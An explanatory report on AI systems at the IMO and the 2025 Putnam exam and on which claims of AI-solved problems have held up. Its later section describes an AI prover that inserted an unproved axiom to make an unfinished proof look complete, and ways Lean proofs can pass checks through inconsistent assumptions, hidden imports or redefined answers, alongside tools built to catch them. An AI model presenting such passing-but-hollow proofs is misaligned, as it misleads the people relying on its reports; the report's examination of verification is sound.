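The task is to find the smallest c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds. A natural first step is to set a = b = n, which shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. More substitutions show that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime r divides some value f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and therefore r, divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So every value of f must be a power of 2. The rest of the proof shows that f(n) is at most 4n and gives an example that reaches this bound, so c = 4. Both models followed this route with minor variations.

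Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. If the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, covering each row with strips to the left and right of its uncovered square takes 2 × 2024 = 4,048 rectangles. A better arrangement needs only 2,112. Finding it takes ingenuity, and the solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Epoch AI infers from the marks that no language model even found the right number.

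The argument predates the contest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had already distinguished results that would attract attention from results that would reveal something new. It pointed out that AlphaProof had solved four IMO problems in 2024 and that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 US olympiad.

Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, provide some support for Epoch AI's view. They claim a gold-level result with publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having the models check and revise their own proofs. If they are right, ordinary models already had the ability to solve the five problems. Epoch AI notes, though, that nobody had independently verified an early version of this claim. Commenters on the coordinator's post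 also noted that the prompts suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. These suggestions are hints, since choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem.

Without such a framework, public models did much worse. When MathArena gave them the 2025 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It solved problem 3 in one of its four entries, each of which it had picked from 32 of its own drafts by comparing them. Grok 4 got 11.9% of the marks. Going from an occasional success to five complete proofs in one submission is a large improvement, even if each problem was already within reach. Epoch AI accepts this and considers reliability the real achievement of 2025. The hardest problem solved is also an incomplete measure of progress. AlphaProof had solved a harder problem than either language model, but it took days and needed the problem translated into Lean, while Gemini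 worked from the exam paper within the students' time limit.

### 2026: claims of full marks

On 22 July 2026, Huawei announced that its system Celia had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, claimed the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. The two companies were the first AI developers to announce results that year, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

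The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO organisers graded the solutions. If so, the arrangements were clearer than in 2025, when the coordinator complained that no formal rules governed AI participation. The article doesn't quote the organisers, so the only evidence it gives for the scores is the companies' statements. It also doesn't say how long the systems had, how much computation they used or whether anyone translated the problems for them.

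The first results to appear may also give too favourable a picture. A student's zero on a problem is still published, as the coordinator pointed out about the 2025 contest, but a company with a poor result may choose not to announce it. Two early claims of full marks come from the most successful entrants and don't show how the average entrant did.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, unofficially tested the 2026 problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom, and on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He said that all four scored 42. The article gives no cost or running time for these tests. More importantly, it doesn't say who marked the proofs, and gaps in well-written proofs are easy to miss. It is also unclear whether the models could look up solutions on the web. His results suggest that full marks weren't limited to a few experimental systems,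 but they are weaker evidence than official grading would be.

Evidence from Canada suggests that widely available AI had become useful for olympiad problems. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), an essay by a high-school student, describes the Repêchage, a take-home test that offered students a possible route to the Canadian team. For the first time, students needed a perfect score to advance, and the organisers discontinued the test because of concerns about cheating. Bradford sees little change in students' results at supervised contests, where they can't use AI.

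The 2026 scores don't show whether AI can solve a problem as hard as problem 6 of 2025. About 1% of students got full marks in each year, but the hardest problems may not have been equally hard. In 2025 five students had perfect papers and six solved problem 6, so that one problem largely decided who got full marks. Three moderately hard problems could produce a similar percentage. If a fifth of the students solved each of them independently, only 0.8% would solve all three. A fair comparison would need the students' marks on each 2026 problem or difficulty ratings like Chen's.

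If the claims of full marks are correct, the systems solved every problem on a new exam, including the hardest. The AI systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 did not manage this, and together with GPT-5.4's 95.2% on the US olympiad of March 2026 it points to rapid progress after the 2025 contest. That progress is compatible with Epoch AI's argument, which concluded that the 2025 result ruled out only extremely fast improvement up to that point and did not predict slow improvement afterwards.

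## What did AI systems do on the December 2025 Putnam exam?

Several AI systems have solved most or all of the twelve problems on the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025, and many of their proofs are public Lean files that anyone can recheck. The best-documented attempt during the exam was by AxiomProver, a Lean prover from the start-up Axiom. Most of the other attempts came after the solutions were online.

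### Eight problems by the end of the exam

Axiom says an official Putnam proctor gave it each session's problems after that session had begun. AxiomProver therefore started with problems that weren't yet public, so contamination is a small concern. By 4 p.m. Pacific time, when the second session ended on the West Coast according to UC Riverside, it had proved eight of the twelve problems in Lean. It proved the other four in the following days, and Axiom released all the proofs on 8 January 2026.

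Blockchain News' *AxiomProver Solves 9 of 12 Putnam Problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker*, an early report based on a social media post of 11 December, instead credited the system with nine solutions and said this would have earned first place the year before. The ninth was most likely one of the four late proofs. Nine perfect solutions are worth 90 points, which was the top score in 2024, but the best student in 2025 scored 110.

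Axiom Math's public repository, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, lists the time, tokens and length of each proof. The last column below applies the students' limit of three hours per part.

| Problem | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Lines of Lean | Solved by 4 p.m. Pacific | Also in 180 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 | 652 | yes | yes |
| A2 | 185 | 6 | 556 | yes | no |
| A3 | 165 | 8 | 1,333 | yes | yes |
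| A4 | 107 | 8 | 960 | yes | yes |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 | 2,054 | no | no |
| A6 | 259 | 16 | 588 | no | no |
| B1 | 270 | 7 | 1,386 | yes | no |
| B2 | 65 | 2 | 417 | yes | yes |
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 | 340 | yes | yes |
| B4 | 112 | 0.25 | 1,061 | no | no |
| B5 | 354 | 18 | 1,495 | yes | no |
| B6 | 494 | 21 | 1,019 | no | no |

By these figures, five of the eight solutions also meet the three-hour limit. A2 misses it by five minutes.

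However, the minutes can't simply be the time from receiving a problem to solving it. *86th Putnam Competition*, a notice from Virginia Commonwealth University, lists the second part as starting at 3 p.m. Eastern time, or noon Pacific. Unless the proctor was somewhere with an earlier start, AxiomProver had at most 240 minutes for the B problems before the cut-off. Yet B1 and B5 count as solved in time, with 270 and 354 minutes, while B4 was solved after the exam, with only 112 minutes.

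One possible explanation is that the company added up the time of several agents working in parallel. Another is that it counted only the successful run, which would also explain the tiny number of tokens for B4. If the minutes include parallel work, B1 and B5 may have met the limit after all. Five is the most likely count based on the repository, but it isn't certain.

### Why eight proofs are not 80 points

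At 10 points each, eight proofs would score 80, enough to place a student 19th. Five would score 50, about five times the average the MAA reported. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) gives AxiomProver 120 out of 120, compared with 110 for the best student and 103 for the best language model writing in prose. Putnam graders awarded the 110, and the 103 is apparently the DeepSeek result, which they also marked. The 120, however, is twelve proofs multiplied by ten points, including the four proofs that came too late.

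No Putnam grader marked AxiomProver's work. This matters less for judging the mathematics than it would if the proofs were in prose, because a Lean proof has no missing steps. According to Axiom Math, all twelve files pass SafeVerify, a tool that checks Lean submissions. But the proofs are for Lean versions of the questions, and the company doesn't explain in its repository or commentary who wrote those versions or how long that took. Outsiders can rerun the proofs, but they have to trust the company about which proofs were finished by 4 p.m.

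AxiomProver also had feedback from Lean, which students don't get, and it wasn't eligible to compete because only enrolled undergraduates without a bachelor's degree may enter.

The score of 80 could be too low in one respect, because unfinished Lean proofs earn no partial credit. A student who had almost finished B4 might have received 8 or 9 points for it.

### A4: 2025 matrices in three dimensions

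Two square matrices, or grids of numbers, commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result, which is usually not the case. Problem A4 asks for the smallest k for which 2025 real k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each one commutes with the two next to it and with none of the others.

The answer is 3. With k = 1, the matrices are ordinary numbers, which all commute. With k = 2, none of the matrices can be a multiple of the identity matrix, because such a matrix commutes with everything. For any other 2-by-2 matrix M, the matrices that commute with M also commute with one another. The first and third matrices both commute with the second, so they would commute with each other, which the problem forbids.

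It remains to find 2025 matrices that work for k = 3. AxiomProver's idea was to take a unit vector vᵢ for each matrix and let Pᵢ be the projection onto the line through vᵢ. Applying two projections to a vector x gives

PᵢPⱼx = (vᵢ·vⱼ)(vⱼ·x) vᵢ and PⱼPᵢx = (vᵢ·vⱼ)(vᵢ·x) vⱼ.

If vᵢ and vⱼ are perpendicular, vᵢ·vⱼ is 0 and both results are zero, so the projections commute. Otherwise one result points along vᵢ and the other along vⱼ, so they commute only if the two lines are the same. The problem is now to find 2025 different lines in space such that only neighbours are perpendicular.

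One choice that works is to take the directions

wⱼ = (cos jθ, sin jθ, h), with θ = 2024π/2025 and h² = −cos θ.

These vectors lie on a cone, and each step turns almost halfway around it. Their products are

wᵢ·wⱼ = cos((i − j)θ) − cos θ,

which is zero only when (i − j)θ equals θ or −θ, up to complete turns. Since θ is 1012/2025 of a turn and 1012 and 2025 have no common factor, this happens only for neighbours. Dividing each vector by its length gives the unit vectors without changing any angles.

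Axiom reports that one of its mathematicians quickly found matrices that work for k = 2025 and suspected that the answer grew with the number of matrices. Another guessed 3 after ruling out 2, but together they found examples only for up to ten matrices. AxiomProver took 107 minutes, and most of its 960-line proof checks that the circle of vectors has the right properties.

The company presents this as a contrast between the machine's geometric thinking and people's algebraic instinct, but a single solution is weak evidence for that. In the discussion *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Joseph Myers welcomed the comparison but suggested having several AIs attempt each problem many times. Researchers could then compare the range of AI approaches with the range among students.

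### A6: counting factors of two

Problem A6 defines the sequence 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776, … by b₀ = 0 and bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1. Contestants had to show that, for every k ≥ 1, the number b₂ₙ − 2bₙ with n = 2ᵏ is divisible by 2 exactly 2k + 2 times. For k = 1, this number is b₄ − 2b₂ = 2776 − 8 = 2768 = 16 × 173, which has 2k + 2 = 4 factors of 2.

Only six of the top 507 students got full marks on A6. Axiom wrote when it released the proofs that none of its own mathematicians solved the problem. One of them recognised a connection with p-adic dynamics, which was the right idea, but he couldn't finish. That field studies repeated operations using a notion of distance based on divisibility by a prime.

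There is a fairly short proof that needs only polynomials. Let f(x) = 2x² + x + 1, and let F be the polynomial obtained by applying f n times. Then F(0) = bₙ, and F has whole-number coefficients:

F(x) = bₙ + cx + dx² + …

Applying f another n times to bₙ gives b₂ₙ, so b₂ₙ = F(bₙ) and

b₂ₙ − 2bₙ = (c − 1)bₙ + d·bₙ² + ….

The coefficient d and all later ones are even because f(x) differs from x + 1 only by 2x². If we ignore terms with even coefficients, each application of f adds 1, so no x² or higher terms appear.

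Suppose bₙ and c − 1 each have exactly k + 1 factors of 2. Then (c − 1)bₙ has exactly 2k + 2. Every later term has at least 2k + 3, because bₙ² has 2k + 2 and the coefficient has at least one more. The sum therefore has exactly 2k + 2 factors of 2.

The supposition holds for k = 1, where bₙ = 4 and c = 5, because 4 and 5 − 1 both have two factors of 2. When n doubles, b₂ₙ equals 2bₙ plus a number with at least 2k + 2 factors of 2, so b₂ₙ has exactly one more factor of 2 than bₙ. The new value of c is c·F′(bₙ), which differs from c² by a multiple of 2ᵏ⁺³. Since c² − 1 = (c − 1)(c + 1), and c + 1 has exactly one factor of 2, the new c − 1 also has one more factor of 2 than the old one, so the supposition holds for every k.

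AxiomProver took 259 minutes and used 16 million tokens, more tokens than for any problem except B5 and B6. Axiom describes its treatment of the derivative as clunky and calls the result a victory for brute force. But the finished proof has only 588 lines, and other systems had less trouble with the problem than human contestants' scores would suggest.

### A5: obvious on paper, 2,054 lines in Lean

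Problem A5 was to find which patterns of ups and downs are most common among permutations of the numbers 1 to n. The permutation 1, 3, 2, 4, for example, has the pattern up, down, up. The answer is the two patterns that alternate between up and down. With n = 4, five permutations go up, down, up, but only one goes up three times.

The company's mathematicians and AxiomProver both had the idea of cutting each permutation at its largest or smallest number. Let f(s) be the number of permutations with pattern s. The largest number can be at position k only if the permutation goes up just before it and down just after it, and the smallest only if the permutation goes down and then up. So at an interior position, exactly one of them can occur if the pattern changes direction there, and neither can if it doesn't. At each end, exactly one can occur.

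Once we have fixed the cut, we choose which k − 1 of the remaining n − 1 numbers go on the left. The two sides can then be arranged independently. Each permutation has two possible cuts, one at its largest number and one at its smallest, so

2f(s) = sum over all allowed positions k of C(n − 1, k − 1) · f(left part) · f(right part),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the left-hand numbers and an empty part counts as 1. For up, down, up, all four positions are allowed and the sum is 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10, which gives f(s) = 5.

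An alternating pattern allows every position, and its left and right parts are also alternating. If alternating patterns are best for shorter permutations, each term in its sum is as large as possible. Any other pattern has at least one forbidden position and loses that term, so its sum is smaller.

The cutting step takes more work in Lean. The numbers on the left of the cut might be 2, 5 and 6, which have to be renumbered to give a permutation of 1, 2 and 3. The proof has to define the renumbering and show that it preserves every up and down and can be undone. The ends need separate treatment. AxiomProver's proof took 518 minutes and is the longest of its twelve.

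Other systems' results also show the contrast with A6. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several provers, with line counts excluding comments and blank lines. The times for Google's LEAP prover come from its own paper.

| System | A5, minutes | A5, lines | A6, minutes | A6, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 518 | 1,878 | 259 | 468 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 2,040 | 3,263 | 89 | 835 |
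| Seed-Prover 1.5 | not solved | – | 240 | 881 |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | not solved | – | 60 | 123 |
| LEAP prover | 122 | – | 90 | – |

All five systems solved A6, which almost no students solved, but two failed on A5, which Axiom's mathematicians could explain in a couple of paragraphs. A6 is mainly algebra with whole numbers, which Lean handles well once the prover has a plan. A5 requires the prover to build and compare collections of permutations.

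The solution to Problem A3 is also much shorter in words than in code. Two players take turns changing one digit of a string of 0s, 1s and 2s by 1, starting from all 0s and never repeating a string. The player who can't move loses. The second player wins by always switching the first nonzero digit between 1 and 2. This splits all the strings except the starting one into pairs, so whenever the first player reaches a new string, its partner is still unused. AxiomProver's proof takes 1,333 lines, while Aristotle's takes 103 by the stricter count, so some of the length depends on the prover.

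### The other attempts

The other systems worked under different conditions, which the table summarises.

| System | Announced | Result | Time | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | December 2025 | 8 of 12 on the day, later 12 | exam day, then several more days | Lean |
| Nomos 1 (Nous Research) | December 2025 | 87 of 120 points | separate runs for the two parts | a human expert |
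| Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | 19 December 2025 | 11 of 12 | half an hour to 9 hours per problem | Lean |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 20 January 2026 | 12 of 12 | half an hour to 34 hours per problem | Lean |
| LEAP prover (Google) | June 2026 | 12 of 12 | 13 to 122 minutes per problem | Lean |

Nomos 1 is the only system in the table that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Nous Research's *Nomos 1* describes it as a specialised version of an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The program around the model collects many solutions to a problem, groups them by conclusion and keeps the group it judges to be correct. It then compares the remaining solutions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and submits the winner. Grouping probably helps less on problems that ask only for a proof, because every solution has the same conclusion.

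The ordinary Qwen model scored 24 points with the same program, according to Nous Research, so most of the 87 points came from the extra training. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just released Nomos 1* reports eight perfect solutions and says that the grader, who had once finished in the Putnam's top 200, didn't know where the papers came from. Such grading is better than the developer's own, but it isn't official. On the 2025 exam, 87 points would have placed somewhat above 19th. The article says the score would have placed second, but that is true only of the 2024 contest, whose top score of 90 the article gives as the 2025 figure.

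Official graders gave the DeepSeekMath-V2 framework 103 points, so it has the stronger claim among systems that write in prose. Neither result shows what the system could have done under exam conditions.

ByteDance's system solved eleven of the twelve problems, missing only A5. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Seed-Prover 1.5* that the slowest solution, B1, took nine hours. Five took two hours or less and a sixth took about three. Each problem had a computation limit equivalent to 40 days on one Nvidia H20 chip. Using all of that in nine hours would take more than 100 chips, so elapsed time is a poor measure of how much computation the system used. The company hasn't released the model, as one of its developers confirmed in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025).

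Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude Opus 4.5 inside a general coding program, with no model trained specially for Lean. It worked on one thing at a time, without internet search, and started from ByteDance's Lean statements. Liu and colleagues report a budget of roughly $50 each for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. The team announced the result in the discussion *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026), where Lean users asked how much of the set-up humans had chosen.

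The same paper reports that the agent solved only four problems when it lacked a tool for writing and checking informal proofs. With the tool, it solved every problem except A5, where it repeatedly got stuck on the key lemma. It solved A5 after a separate agent took over that lemma and got a hint from GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues think the main agent had accumulated too much text to stay focused on one goal.

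They also tested two ways of writing the informal proof for B4. Repeatedly correcting one proof led to a Lean solution within five rounds, whereas writing ten independent proofs did not. This fits the move from sampling to revision on PutnamBench, but they tested only one problem.

Results can also vary between runs of the same system. Liu and colleagues credit Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, with ten problems, all except A5 and B4. When Google's researchers gave it two attempts, it solved nine, including B4 but not A5, B5 or B6. A5 was the only problem it missed in both tests. A difference of one or two problems between systems therefore isn't good evidence that one is better.

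Another attempt used Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the twelve problems for about three days, far longer than the exam allows, with web search disabled. The paper gives an unusually exact account of human involvement, reporting that people intervened only to resume sessions after crashes and usage limits.

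### What the LEAP prover added to a general model

Google's LEAP prover has the fastest complete set of solutions. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 822 minutes for all twelve problems, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. No problem took longer than 122 minutes, so each was solved within the students' three hours. However, the systems used different models and amounts of computation. The LEAP prover was given only the Lean statements, without reference proofs, but Google's paper came out six months after the exam, when the solutions had long been public and could have been in a recent model's training data.

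The LEAP prover used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not trained specially for Lean. When the model had to write a complete Lean proof in one go, it solved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each. Within LEAP, it solved all twelve in at most two runs. Hilbert, which used the same Gemini model and a specialised Lean model, solved four, although each run could last up to seven days.

Like Hilbert, the LEAP prover first tries to prove a goal directly and splits it into lemmas if that fails, but it doesn't use a specialised Lean model.

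One addition is a shared record of all goals, plans and lemmas. A goal may have several plans, and proving every lemma in any one of them proves the goal. If two plans need the same lemma, the system proves it once and uses it in both. It can also record lemmas that aren't needed yet but might help later. No lemma may depend on itself, even indirectly, because the argument would be circular.

The other addition is a reviewer, a language model that judges whether the proposed lemmas are easier than the goal. Lean can't do this, and it accepts a plan that reduces a theorem to itself under a different name, because the theorem follows from itself.

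When Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer, the system reasoned in a circle on A5. The goal was to show that two collections of permutations have the same size. The system expanded the definitions to get a new lemma, then reversed the expansion and proposed the original statement as the next lemma. It treated this as progress and repeated the loop until its budget ran out. Without the reviewer, it failed on A5 in all eight runs, whereas the full system needed two runs to solve it. The recorded failure shows why the reviewer helped on A5, but one problem can't show how much it helps in general.

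The researchers tested the other parts on Lean-IMO-Bench, a Lean version of the 60 olympiad problems in IMO-ProofBench.

| System or version | Basic half | Advanced half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent adapted to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP prover without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Full LEAP prover | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Sharing lemmas added three problems out of 30 in the basic half and five in the advanced half. Most of the improvement over Gemini alone came from the rest of the framework, of which error messages are an important part. On the basic half, Gemini solved 36.6% of problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, more than with 128 separate attempts. The specialised Goedel-Prover-V2 didn't benefit from the same feedback, probably because reading errors and revising a long proof require more general skills.

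Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini correct prose proofs to translate into Lean, but the share of problems it solved in 128 attempts stayed at 20.0% and 3.3%. At least on these problems, Gemini needed a way to write a long formal proof in pieces and repair each piece, rather than more mathematical ideas.

The adapted Numina system used the same Gemini model and scored much lower, which suggests that the framework's design matters. But its developers had built it around Claude, and it reached 76.7% and 43.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model and Gemini as an adviser. Some of the LEAP prover's lead may therefore come from a better match with Gemini. The LEAP framework also helps little with geometry, where the prover solved only one problem in each half.

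### The next exam

The next Putnam is on Saturday 5 December 2026, according to CU Boulder's *Putnam exam* page, which still describes the old timetable of two three-hour sessions. As of early October 2026, no AI developer seems to have announced an entry.

The new timetable of four 90-minute sessions would make a comparison under exam conditions stricter for systems that work on all of a session's problems in parallel, because they would have 90 minutes for each problem instead of 180. On the 2025 problems, AxiomProver needed less than 90 minutes for two of its twelve solutions, and the LEAP prover for eight of its twelve.

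## Which claims of independent solutions have held up?

A claim that an AI solved a problem by itself can fail in five ways. The proof may have a gap, the formal statement may not match the original problem, or the proof file may rely on an unproved assumption. Somebody may already have published the solution, or people may have steered the search. Several of the clearest cases involve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős's problems on a website, and AI developers have used the list to test their models since 2025.

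### Gaps in the proof

Google used AI to look for solutions to 700 problems that Bloom's site labelled open, and human experts then evaluated the candidates. Of 200 candidates that they marked correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Some of the other 187 may have been valid proofs that answered a trivial reading of a vague question.

Much stronger models still make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, about half of them unverified. Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but they reflect only the errors found in those first days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he presents as his group's own, found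 mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A mistake can be harmless, so this doesn't mean that all 11 results are false.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof that Lean accepts has no gaps, but it may prove something other than the problem, as the faulty PutnamBench statements showed. Suppose a theorem assumes that a natural number n is less than 0. No such n exists, so the theorem is true whatever it claims, and Lean will accept a short proof. Contradictions between assumptions can be less obvious than this, and the assumptions may appear well above the theorem in the file. Jason Rute warned other Lean users about inconsistent assumptions in December 2025, though he said that AI systems had rarely exploited such tricks so far.

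A much larger dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines. According to Shurui Liu, critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal theorem. Rerunning the proof can't settle this, because people have to read the definitions and the theorem to judge what they mean.

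### Unproved assumptions

A Lean file can use an axiom without proving it, as the supposed proof of Putnam A2 did with two concavity axioms. An AI may do this when it gets stuck. After Junqi Liu started a discussion in January 2026 to announce the Numina team's Putnam result, Eric Wieser tried the public demo on a small theorem he was planning to add to Mathlib. He wrote in the discussion that the agent seemed "rather eager to give up and use an axiom".

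Wieser suspected he had stated the theorem incorrectly, and Joseph Myers agreed. The theorem used Hausdorff measure, which generalizes length, area and volume. Mathlib's version differs from the usual area or volume by a constant factor, so the theorem was probably false as written. Reporting the problem would have been the most useful response, but by using an axiom, the agent could instead produce a file that looked finished.

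Liu and colleagues report that their agent sometimes noticed false statements while formalising a research paper and corrected them itself. This is useful in research, where the first version of a lemma is often slightly wrong, but in a contest it would mean changing the question. A checker therefore has to compare the statement that was proved with a fixed original, as well as look for unproved assumptions.

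Lean users had discussed such checks in May 2025, after DeepSeek found a bug. Rute (2025) asked in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* how Mathlib made sure that the kernel, the small program at Lean's core that checks each step, had really accepted a proof. He also asked how it ruled out extra axioms and confirmed that the theorem was in Lean's record with the expected statement. Wieser (2025) proposed an option to reject nonstandard axioms in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, and the developer of SafeVerify replied that his tool already did this.

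### How SafeVerify and comparator recheck a proof

In everyday work, Lean users look for a blue double tick beside a theorem, which means the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick also appears if the theorem depends on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. Listing the theorem's axioms reveals this, because Lean records unfinished proofs as a special axiom. A program called lean4checker can then run the stored proofs through the kernel again. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks for malicious proofs, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

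SafeVerify compares two compiled files. The target file contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and the submission contains the same theorem with a proof. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in the index of Lean packages, describes the procedure:

1. SafeVerify runs the contents of both files through the kernel again.
2. It looks for every definition and theorem from the target in the submission, with the same name and the same statement. Completed definitions must also have the same content.
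3. It rejects the submission if any proof uses an axiom outside Lean's three standard ones.

The standard axioms are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics. One, for example, allows the choice of an element from any nonempty collection. The maintainers of PutnamBench have used SafeVerify on some submissions to their leaderboard.

SafeVerify doesn't recheck imports, the other files that a proof builds on. Rute pointed out in September 2025 that these include new files supplied with the submission, so a false lemma could be hidden in one of them. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one could alter other files on the computer. SafeVerify doesn't protect against this because it starts from files that are already compiled.

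Comparator, a newer tool from the organisation that develops Lean, deals with both problems. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the submission can change, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem and every definition used to state it match the trusted version. It then checks the axioms and runs the whole proof, including imported files, through the kernel. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, users can add a second, independently written kernel in case the official one has a bug. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, uses Comparator to check every submission.

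Neither tool can check whether the trusted statement matches the English problem. Problems that ask for an answer are also open to the loophole that Adam Topaz found in PutnamBench. In Putnam A2, for instance, a system could define b as "the smallest number for which the upper bound holds" instead of 4/π². It would then need only a crude bound on the sine and a general fact about limits to prove that such a number exists. Comparator would accept this, although a student who wrote it would get little or no credit. The comparator documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

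The tools also cannot show how someone obtained a proof, so a file can pass whether it came after fifty failed runs or from an AI working alone.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented ten Erdős problems as solved by GPT-5, but the model had found existing solutions. The claim began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem on Bloom's list and it found a paper with the solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others, as Scientific American reports.

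Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that the problems had been open for decades. "Found" could mean discovering a proof or locating a paper, but "previously unsolved" was false.

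Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). He explained that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI employees who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder reports that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had done but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

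Even after the correction, the result was a real achievement, because an old theorem can be hard to find when it is stated in unfamiliar terms. Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature useful and impressive. But the result was not evidence that GPT-5 could prove something new.

An AI can also write its own proof of a result that somebody has already proved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalised them in Lean. Shurui Liu notes that one of them, Problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. A solution could easily have been in the model's training data.

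Apparently new solutions turn out to have precedents often enough to affect how much weight to give any new claim. Of Google's 13 meaningfully correct solutions, eight were already in the literature and five seemed new, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The same survey lists about 60 entries on Erdős problems with no significant human involvement and no comparable literature. For about 25 others, people found comparable literature only afterwards. Nearly 30% of these apparently new results therefore had a precedent, and the share may rise as people keep looking.

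After OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that some of the key ideas might have come from their unpublished work, according to Shurui Liu. Their suggestion doesn't prove that the model used their ideas, but even a thorough search of published papers can't rule it out.

### Solutions accepted as new

The claim to have solved Erdős Problem 728, from the same group of January 2026 results, has held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The forum member KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, looked for one to Problem 728 and found none.

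The claim still needs some qualification. The original question was vague, so the people discussing it had to decide what Erdős had meant. Tao described the solution as "more or less autonomous", because the AI had received some feedback after a first attempt, and noted that others had proved similar results by similar methods. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he has also warned that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty and that nobody has seriously tried some of the easier ones. A problem's age is therefore poor evidence of its difficulty.

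Such doubts apply much less to a solution from May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Finer grids give more. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight from steps such as 3/5 across and 4/5 up. Each pair has two ends, so this gives about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 such neighbours per point and about 18n pairs.

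Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any positive ε it is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. According to OpenAI (2026), an internal model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ. Will Sawin later refined the result, giving δ = 0.014.

The steps in Erdős's grids correspond to fractions built from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. One such fraction is 3/5 + 4i/5, which has length 1. The model instead used an infinite sequence of larger number systems. Along this sequence, a fixed set of ordinary primes splits into more and more factors, and combining these factors gives a rapidly growing number of steps of length 1. The construction then represents numbers from these systems as points in the plane.

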